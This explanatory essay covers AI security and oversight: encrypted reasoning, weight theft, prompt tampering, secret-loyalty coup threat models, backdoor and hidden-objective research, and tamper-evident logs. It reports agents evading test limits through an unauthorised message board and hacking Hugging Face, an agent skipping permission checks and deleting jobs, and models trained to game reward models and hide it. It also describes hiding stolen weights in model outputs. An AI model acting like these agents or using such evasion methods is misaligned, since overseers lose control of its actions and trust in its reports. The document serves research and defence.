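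So the secrecy must serve some other purpose. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for problems such as signs that the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model can reason freely, so OpenAI would not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", but didn't explain the latter.

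Simon Willison, a developer outside OpenAI, interpreted the phrase in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on the reasoning. Such training is a form of *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the output of another. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gave the same explanation and noted that OpenAI had since accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models.

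Anthropic says in its help article *Preserved thinking* that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It adds that a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI removes reasoning from a request if the customer has moved that reasoning to another organisation or a less capable model, "as one of our safeguards against distillation".

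The monitoring argument from 2024 is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could show customers the reasoning and still choose not to train on it. But it would probably face complaints whenever the reasoning was rude or alarming, and might then be tempted to clean it up. The argument about copying is more direct, but preventing copying also benefits the companies commercially, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy is due to safety.

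### Two failures in early 2026

In January and February 2026, customers found that having a complete copy of the encrypted reasoning didn't mean they could use it.

A block is normally supposed to work whether the customer uses Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. On 23 January the API began rejecting some blocks for having an invalid signature. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix requests between the three platforms, each of which still worked by itself. Anthropic announced a fix about two and a half hours after it reported finding the problem, but the fix covered only new requests. Blocks from an eight-hour period could still fail if sent to a different platform, and customers couldn't repair them because they didn't have the key.

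The February failure affected users of LiteLLM, a program that spreads a business's requests over several accounts with AI providers. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM treated these accounts as interchangeable. It might send the bank's first request to one OpenAI organisation and the follow-up, with the encrypted reasoning, to another. The follow-up failed because the second organisation's requests couldn't use that reasoning.

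If LiteLLM had chosen at random among four such accounts, three out of four follow-ups would have gone to the wrong one. An agent that needed five follow-ups would have finished about one task in a thousand. LiteLLM's developers solved the problem by labelling each block with the account it came from and sending it back there. On 3 March they extended the fix to responses that arrive in small pieces, where the label had been missing.

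These were accidents, but a developer can also make a customer's blocks useless on purpose. *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation that shares its title with a help article, says the API can leave out reasoning from another account that is "no longer in good standing". A bank that lost its account in a dispute could still have every block on its own disks but be unable to continue from them.

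### One key for everybody?

The error messages in February were for a mismatched organisation ID. Kankute and colleagues concluded that each organisation had its own key. But OpenAI could produce the same error with one key for everybody, by putting the organisation's ID in each block before encrypting it and checking the ID after decrypting it.

In May, Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks from one account in a different account, as long as the blocks were unaltered. He inferred that each company probably encrypted all its customers' reasoning with one global key that it did not change often. OpenAI had rejected blocks from other accounts in February, and it is not clear why it accepted them in May. It may have checked which account a block came from only for some kinds of account or on some routes.

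A global key would resemble Lavabit's TLS keys, because whoever obtained it could decrypt every customer's blocks. But they would still need the blocks, which with zero data retention are spread across the customers' own computers, whereas the FBI could have intercepted all of Lavabit's traffic in one place.

Green also guessed that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, an open format for encrypted data. A sample in OpenAI's documentation supports this. The sample is a shortened version of a long conversation, not a reasoning block, but OpenAI returns both in an `encrypted_content` field. A Fernet message starts with a version number and its creation time, both unencrypted. The sample's first characters decode to 1764967971, the Unix timestamp for a moment on 5 December 2025, which matches the creation time given elsewhere in the sample. If OpenAI's reasoning blocks use the same format, a customer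 can tell when the server made a block and roughly how much the model wrote, but not what it wrote.

Green recommended that the companies tie each block to one account and one session. According to him, Anthropic saw no security problem but said it might warn developers in its documentation, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his results. In August he added that a group of European researchers had turned his findings into a working attack.

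Both companies now have stricter rules. On four recent Claude models, a block works only in the account that created it or a linked one. OpenAI removes reasoning from another organisation. On their newest models, both companies also check that nobody has edited the conversation before a block. They could enforce all of this with a global key, so we can't tell from the new rules whether they have stopped using one.

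The last check makes it harder to remove private information. If the bank deletes Carol's account number from an old message, the number may still be in the model's later reasoning, where the bank can't search for it. Anthropic therefore tells customers to delete every thinking block after a secret first appears. The model then has to continue without that reasoning.

### Auditing an agent

Suppose the agent approves a payment of 900 dollars to Carol although Alice's order was for 100. The bank's records contain the order, Carol's account record and the approval, so its auditors can establish what the agent received and what it did, but finding out why is harder. The model may have misread the amount, followed an instruction Carol hid in her account record, or noticed the difference and approved the payment anyway. The reasoning might show which of these happened, but the bank has it only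 as ciphertext.

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, Patrick McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept on his computer. He found a 600-character signature with no text. He advises businesses to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail". The API has no setting that returns the full reasoning, and McCanna writes that getting it requires an enterprise agreement.

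A business can request summaries of the reasoning, which OpenAI offered in 2025 partly to help developers "debug" and "audit" their systems. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas. But a summary that reduces 3,000 tokens to 100 could easily leave out a sentence about the amount of Alice's payment, and the auditors couldn't compare the summary with the original.

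The bank could ask Anthropic to decrypt the block from that payment, but its auditors would have to take Anthropic's word for what the block contained. The block's authentication tag wouldn't verify Anthropic's account, since Anthropic has the key and could compute a matching tag for any text. Anthropic could remove this doubt by hashing each block's reasoning together with a secret random value, sending the hash with the block, and revealing the random value only in an audit. The bank could then check the disclosed text against a hash it had received before anybody knew there was a problem.

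Even the full text might mislead the auditors, because a model can write down a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. OpenAI's proposal to monitor its models' reasoning was conditional on that reasoning being "faithful and legible". So the bank should record every action the agent takes, whether or not it can read the reasoning, and require an employee to approve large payments.

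### Ciphertext as evidence

Suppose Alice sues the bank, and a court orders the bank to produce everything it has about the payment. The bank can hand over the order and the approval in readable form, but it has the reasoning only as ciphertext. It isn't hiding anything, so threatening it with a fine, as the court did with Levison, would not help.

The court would have to involve the developer. If the bank uses OpenAI's default settings, OpenAI stores responses for 30 days and can restore the reasoning from them, so it presumably has its own copy. If the bank has zero data retention, the bank may have the only copy of the encrypted blocks, which only OpenAI can decrypt. As long as the bank has saved the blocks, a court could still get the reasoning by obtaining them from the bank and ordering OpenAI to decrypt them.

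Unlike Hushmail, OpenAI wouldn't need to wait for anyone to log in. The order could also be narrow. The bank would pick out the blocks from Alice's payment, and OpenAI would decrypt only those, without giving anyone a key that might decrypt other customers' reasoning. Courts don't seem to have dealt with such a case yet.

The bank could also delete the blocks before a dispute arises. It has a good reason to, since they might contain customers' private data, but it would be destroying evidence that it has never been able to read and that might have helped it. If the bank blames the developer for the wrong payment, only the developer can read the reasoning in any blocks it receives.

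### How much secrecy is needed?

AI companies have good reason to keep raw reasoning from the general public, because large amounts of it could help someone build a copy of the model without its safeguards. Encryption also gives the customer some protection. If the bank accidentally shares a transcript, outsiders can't read whatever the model wrote about Carol's finances in its reasoning.

These arguments are much weaker for an audit. A company that wants to copy a model needs a great many examples, while the bank's auditors need perhaps twenty blocks from one afternoon. A developer could decrypt those for an identified customer, or for an outside expert who has agreed to keep them confidential, and reveal very little that a rival could use. Since the reasoning may show that the model was at fault, it would be better if the developer did not decide alone which requests to accept.

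## Who can copy or change the model itself?

Some of the developer's employees can copy or change a model, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts or machines. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and doesn't need the huge number of examples that distillation takes. Changing the model often requires less access than copying it, because someone can alter what a chatbot tells Bob without touching the weights.

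### Weights have to be readable to run

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit. But to answer Bob, the GPUs have to multiply the numbers that represent his words by the weights, so every group of GPUs running the model needs a decrypted copy. There can be many such groups, some in other companies' data centres. In February 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

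Hushmail's server could discard Bob's private key when he logged out, leaving his mail unreadable until he logged in again. A popular model is always in use, so its developer has no similar opportunity to discard the key that decrypts it.

Special hardware can reduce the number of people who can access the decrypted copies. A key service can release the key to the weights only to servers that prove, by remote attestation, that they are running an approved program. An administrator who copies the encrypted file can't then decrypt it elsewhere. The weaknesses already described, such as unencrypted GPU memory, remain. This arrangement also gives a lot of power to whoever approves the programs, since they could approve one that copies the weights out.

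### Approval by two people

At Hushmail, one administrator could probably have changed the login program alone. AI developers try to prevent this for weights by requiring two people to agree. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. An employee who needs the weights identifies themselves with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
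3. A second person approves it at that time.
4. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

A hacker therefore can't get the weights with one employee's stolen password. OpenAI also lists approval by several people among its protections. In 2024 Anthropic planned to go further by giving researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

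The method depends on the second person taking the request seriously. Anthropic has found that people get careless at a similar task, approving commands before its programming agent runs them on their computers. Its February 2026 risk report says this review "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly every command is harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but a trusted colleague with a plausible reason might still get quick approval.

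Two employees can also work together. Anthropic's security standard for its stronger models covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not sophisticated insiders. The company widened this exception on 14 May 2025, the month the standard first came into use. Before then, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That seems to include everyone who could use the approval procedure. The procedure still makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them, which is at least more candid than Hushmail's promise about its employees.

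The exception remained in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic said no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic listed ten protections for its weights but withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

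An insider who got past the approval system would still have to copy the weights, which are a very large file, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the places where it keeps them. In 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and hoped to make them strict enough that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed.

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying a two-terabyte file over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the connection were limited to 10 megabits per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, the copy would take about 18.5 days.

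A thief could shorten the transfer by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. This makes the model slightly worse but reduces the file to half a terabyte, which takes 4.6 days to send. If the limit applies to each machine separately and the thief controls ten machines, sending it takes about 11 hours. So the limit has to cover everything leaving the protected area, and somebody has to respond to the alarm. Even then, the limit doesn't stop a person from carrying a drive out of a data centre. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its goals, as it was building more of its own data centres.

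The developer can't reduce the limit to zero either, because the model's answers have to leave the server. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for example by choosing between two equally likely words to send a 0 or a 1. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a defence against this in 2025, in which a trusted computer recalculates the answers and looks for words the model was unlikely to have chosen. On a model with 30 billion weights, the defence slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. If the same factor applied to the 18.5-day example, copying the file would take about ten years.

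### RAND's five levels

Much of the current discussion of weight security goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop. The budgets in the table are the report's upper estimates for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Budget |
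|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. A developer has to defend against all of them, since a thief will choose the easiest. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, where a limit on data leaving the data centre doesn't protect them.

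Anthropic doesn't publish a RAND level for itself. Its standard covers the crime syndicates in level 3, but it excludes insiders who can request access, so Anthropic seems to promise less than the full level. The top level is much further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

One likely requirement is to cut the most sensitive computers off from other networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much the isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had done less about physical security for these prototypes. OpenAI was also tightening its protection. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the company was paying particular attention to encrypting the weights of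 Astra, its new model.

Somebody can also misuse a model without copying it. In early 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get an API key for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for about two weeks, until Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip. They didn't take the model's weights. If they had, ending their access wouldn't have stopped them from using the model, because a developer can't disable a copy on somebody else's computer.

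A rival that learns the developer's training methods may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can reveal some of these methods in a brief conversation.

### Three ways to change what Bob gets

Limits on outgoing data don't protect a model from alteration, because the attacker only has to bring a small amount of data in. In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues added 250 harmful documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. All the models learned to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, and the larger ones didn't need more documents. Teaching a model a subtler behaviour might take more documents.

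Altering the weights through training takes time and access to the developer's most closely guarded systems. Changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, is much easier. Somebody who can edit it could add the sentence "Recommend Carol's bank when users ask about savings", which might change the very next answer. Neither adding nor deleting the sentence changes the weights.

The third method is to send Bob's question to a different model. Companies do this openly for ordinary reasons, such as cost and safety. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was switching models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a related practice in which the model refuses more requests about hacking from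 accounts the company considers higher risk. There are good reasons for this, but a company could use the same systems to give Bob worse answers than everyone else.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting went unnoticed and kept Anthropic's filters against biological weapons from blocking anything for the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to the blog's review of the August report. The setting also stopped the filters from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The weights were the same throughout, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

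### The Grok prompt

The best-documented case of an unauthorised change involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

The next day xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its "internal policies and core values". The company already required such changes to be reviewed, but the person responsible, whom xAI did not name, had got around the review.

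xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers day and night. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders can comment on the published prompts, but they can't tell whether the server is using them. Hushmail's users had the same problem with the applet's published source code.

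People noticed the change quickly because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South African politics, many users might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary opinions. Users discovered an earlier change in February 2025 by getting Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is worth trying, but the model can refuse or make something up.

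### Secret loyalties

A change to the weights could be much harder to find than a line in a prompt. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn about *secret loyalties*. A model with a secret loyalty would work normally for everybody while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Their argument is mainly about future systems that are more capable than those of 2025. In outline:

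1. A senior person at an AI company, or someone else who controls training, gives a model a secret loyalty.
2. The model hides it during tests and acts on it only when it is unlikely to be caught.
3. Companies, government departments and armed forces adopt the model.
4. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
5. The person it serves uses all these systems to take power.

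*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence for the second step. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

But a secretly loyal model would have a much harder task than recognising a date. In situations it wasn't trained for, it would need to work out what helps its master and whether anyone is likely to find out. Training a model to do this reliably would probably take a lot of data and testing. Each mistake might expose the plan, and so might any colleague who asked what the data was for. Customers also use models from several companies, so one company's model might catch another's secretly loyal one.

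Davidson and colleagues expect the first of these obstacles to shrink as AI does more of the research, because a conspirator will need fewer human colleagues. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Rival models are a better safeguard for a business that can choose its supplier than for an army that has built its systems around one supplier.

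No one has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a model that people use, and the last two steps are especially speculative. But the first step is an ordinary insider attack, which a company has good reason to prevent even if a coup is very unlikely. One of Anthropic's goals is to find out whether insiders, outside attackers or AI models have manipulated its training.

An accident at Anthropic shows how such a change might escape attention. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to the blog's review, automatic monitoring did not cover any of these agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem only because the jobs were gone. An edit to a training job would have been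 less obvious. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested whether people can find a purpose that someone has hidden in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and used made-up documents to teach the model about them. The model learned to write answers aimed at high scores, even when this made them worse for the user, and to avoid admitting it.

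Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, as a customer would, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and studied the model's internal calculations with *sparse autoencoders*, which break these calculations down into patterns a person can try to interpret. They also got the model to reveal information by putting it in unusual situations, such as writing the user's side of a conversation.

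Three out of three is encouraging, but the test used only one model, and the teams knew it was an exercise. A real saboteur might also delete the training documents that revealed the objective. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same model to AI agents that investigate other models. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

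Bob is in the position of the fourth team. Someone checking Hushmail's applet could save the file and take it apart, and if the published source was accurate, they could read what the program did. Even an auditor with a complete copy of a model's weights can't read them that way. A hash could prove that the auditor has the same file as the server, but that file might have contained a secret loyalty from the beginning.

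### Which model is answering?

Outsiders have had more success with the narrower question of whether a company is running the model it claims to run. When the weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models, they can test this by running the genuine model themselves and comparing the two.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether a company's service was running the genuine model. They sent each prompt several times to both the service and the genuine model, then measured whether the two sets of answers differed more than chance would explain. They needed several answers because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected typical alterations 77.4% of the time.

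In a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights. Many services compress a model to run it more cheaply, and software faults can also change the answers, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a company was cheating. Still, customers who thought they were getting Meta's model were often getting something slightly different.

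A company that wants to deceive its customers can make a substituted model harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text often missed a compressed copy of the same model, and also had trouble when the company used the substitute for only some requests. A company that recognised the test questions could answer them with the genuine model, just as Hushmail could have sent researchers a clean applet and Bob an altered one.

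Newer tests need less text but more cooperation from the service. Some services report the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues showed in late 2025 that these probabilities for a single word can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compared a service's words with those the genuine model would have picked using the same random numbers, and could identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

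The weights of the main ChatGPT and Claude models aren't public, so outsiders have no genuine copy to compare with the model they're using. They can check whether a model's answers have changed since last week, but they can't tell an approved update from an unauthorised one. If a change affects only Bob's account, a researcher using another account won't find it, so Bob would have to run the test himself.

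A rare trigger is even harder to find. Suppose an altered model behaves differently on one question in 100,000. Someone who tries 1,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of seeing the altered behaviour at all, and might not recognise it as a sign of tampering.

The developer can run a much better test than its customers because it has the weights. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that checks whether its servers' answers come from a particular set of weights. To build it, the company began adding digital signatures to all tokens sent between its systems, and the signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype could expose an insider who secretly switched models on a server, but not a change that Anthropic had approved or a loyalty already present in the weights used for comparison. For now, Bob has to take Anthropic's word for the result, much as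 Hushmail's users would have had to take Hushmail's word if Hushmail had checked its own applet.

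## How could outsiders tell whether a developer had altered its logs?

Outsiders could tell that a developer had altered its logs if they had received a hash of the logs before the change. They could hash the logs again and see whether the result matched. Public logs of website certificates work roughly like this, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to give outsiders such hashes for its internal safety records.

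### Why an editable log is weak evidence

Logs are often the best evidence of what happened inside an AI company. For example, a provider investigating a suspected account theft needs the thief's prompts, and researchers checking whether a model tried to deceive anyone during training need the training transcripts.

Investigating accidents also requires logs. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair, described the incident and asked the British government whether its reporting rules were adequate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which outsiders can hardly do without the company's records. *Embedded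 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development.

The company that keeps the records may also be the one at fault. If transcripts showed that its staff had ignored a warning, it might face lawsuits or have to delay a model, so it would have a motive to edit them. A single employee can have a motive too, for example after reading a former partner's chats. Even an honest company can't prove that it left the logs alone.

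### Linking the entries

Suppose an AI provider logs each time one of its reviewers opens a conversation from Bob's bank. By two o'clock the log has four entries:

1. 09:10, reviewer 7 opened conversation 120.
2. 10:25, reviewer 3 opened conversation 214.
3. 11:40, reviewer 7 opened conversation 388.
4. 13:05, reviewer 5 opened conversation 402.

Reviewer 7 might open conversation 388 without a good reason, then persuade an administrator to change the log's third entry to name reviewer 9 instead. In an ordinary database, the change might leave no trace.

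A *hash chain* makes the change detectable. The server hashes entry 1, then hashes entry 2 together with that result, and so on, so the last hash depends on all four entries. If the administrator changes entry 3, the hashes for entries 3 and 4 no longer match. The administrator can recalculate both, but if the provider sent the original last hash to the bank at two o'clock, the new one won't match the bank's copy, which nobody at the provider can change.

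Chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million entries is still there, the bank would have to recalculate the whole chain, which takes a million steps.

### A tree with four entries

A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem by hashing the entries in pairs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records. For the reviewer log, the server hashes each of four entries to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. Finally, it hashes E and F together to get G, called the *tree head*, and sends G to the bank.

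The table shows what happens when the administrator changes entry 3.

| Hash | Calculated from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Entry 1 | Same |
| B | Entry 2 | Same |
| C | Entry 3 | Different |
| D | Entry 4 | Same |
| E | A and B | Same |
| F | C and D | Different |
| G (tree head) | E and F | Different |

The new tree head doesn't match the bank's copy of G. To make them match, the administrator would need to find a false entry with the same hash as the real one, which is practically impossible.

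The bank can also check a single entry without seeing the others. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the provider sends the entry with D and E. The bank hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F. If the result is G, the entry is in the log. Apart from the entry, the provider has revealed only two hashes, so it can use one log for all its customers without showing them one another's entries.

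Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. The proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, three for eight, and 20 for about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). At 32 bytes per hash, that last proof is only 640 bytes long.

The bank also has to check that the provider has only added entries to the log. Suppose four more entries arrive by six o'clock. The provider sends the new tree head and a hash, J, that covers the four new entries. If the bank hashes G and J together and gets the new head, the first four entries haven't changed.

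In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach of Rice University describe a log whose operator nobody has to trust. The operator must prove that an entry is still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. Commercial products at the time relied on "write only" hardware, which protects a log only if the hardware works correctly. Crosby and Wallach's software recorded more than 1,750 events a second, enough to log a million reviewer accesses in under ten minutes, so speed does not prevent an AI developer from keeping such a log.

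### False and missing entries

A Merkle tree protects an entry only after the log's operator has committed to it. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may turn dishonest at an unknown time, and they claim to detect changes only to events recorded before then. After that, the operator can falsely write "reviewer 9" in the original entry, and every hash will match.

How often the provider sends out tree heads matters for the same reason. If it sends one every hour, the administrator has up to an hour to change an entry before anyone outside has a hash that covers it.

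The operator can also leave an event out of the log. A tamper-evident log would not have helped when an AI agent at Anthropic deleted other jobs, because automatic monitoring did not cover that agent.

The best way to find a missing entry is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. A bank that holds its own encryption key can use its key service's access record. If that record shows 20,003 requests in a day and the nightly scan accounts for 20,000 of them, the bank can expect three entries in the reviewer log. This comparison wouldn't catch reviewers who read copies saved during the scan.

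Tamper-evident logs don't have to contain users' data, so a provider can keep them and still honor a promise to delete that data. It can log a hash of each conversation mixed with a random value, then delete the conversation and the random value after 30 days. The remaining hash proves that a conversation existed, but nobody can work out from it what the conversation was about, including an investigator who arrives after the deletion.

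### Two versions of one log

An operator can defeat all these checks by keeping two logs. It shows the bank a tree in which entry 3 lists reviewer 7, and shows an auditor one in which the same entry lists reviewer 9. Each tree is internally consistent and grows properly from day to day. Researchers call this a *split view*. The bank and the auditor can discover it only by comparing their tree heads.

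Certificate Transparency, the system behind the public certificate logs, has the same problem. It is meant to expose website certificates issued to impostors. When someone submits a new certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to the log by a published deadline. Website owners can then search the log for certificates they never requested. But a dishonest operator could show a visitor's browser a log that includes an impostor's certificate and show the website's owner one that doesn't.

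Independent *witnesses* make split views much harder. A witness keeps the last tree head it signed, and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old log. The bank accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The more signatures the bank requires, the more witnesses must cheat for the operator to get two versions of the log signed. If there are five witnesses and the bank requires three signatures, the operator needs six signatures for two versions. Honest witnesses sign only one version, so one dishonest witness who signs both is enough. If the bank requires four signatures, the operator needs eight, and three witnesses would have to sign both versions. But the log then stalls if two witnesses are offline.

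Somebody also has to read the entries. Google distinguishes checks that any user's software can do with few resources from a *full audit*, which requires downloading the whole dataset, and it expects only a few dedicated auditors to do full audits. Anyone can volunteer to audit a public list of certificates, but a log of who opened which customer's conversations is confidential, so the provider would have to choose the auditors or agree to let someone else choose them.

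### Anthropic's reviewer log

When a reviewer reads a conversation kept under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, Anthropic says it records the access in a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify".

This is useful protection against a curious reviewer, but the promise covers only reviewers. An administrator who maintains the log, or a manager who can instruct that administrator, may have more power over it. "Tamper-proof" is also a stronger term than "tamper-evident". It means nobody can change the log, which is hard to guarantee on a computer that Anthropic controls.

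In the article that makes this promise, Anthropic doesn't name anyone outside the company who checks the log. Eligible organisations can add "access transparency audit logs", which presumably show a customer when Anthropic's staff have opened its data. Bob's bank can compare these logs with its key service's record. But if Anthropic produces both the internal log and the customer's copy, the bank can't tell from the copy alone whether an access is missing.

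Anthropic could fix much of this without letting outsiders read any conversations. It could send every customer the same tree head each hour, have witnesses sign it, and give each customer proofs for the log entries about its own data. Bob, who has a personal account, would gain little unless Anthropic extended the system to consumers.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the businesses that use the systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities will be able to demand to see them.

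These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident, so an authority that demands them from a company in 2028 may have no way to check whether somebody edited them first. The logging duties also don't cover most of the records this section is about, because a developer's internal experiments are not high-risk systems on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, but they write those reports themselves.

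### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Some developers have begun to let outsiders examine internal records on site. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

METR's part is the closest to an audit of logs. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will have transcripts and monitoring records from the run. It can also question saved versions of the model from different points in training, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on the logs. If a saved version often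 cheats on a task but the transcripts from that period show no cheating, METR has reason to ask whether some transcripts are missing.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, along with many earlier transcripts. Goodfire will study the models' internal calculations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

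Under the terms, OpenAI keeps a lot of control over what the assessors see and publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can ask for more access but OpenAI decides whether to give it, and that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

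Transluce can, however, report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it takes no payment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so.

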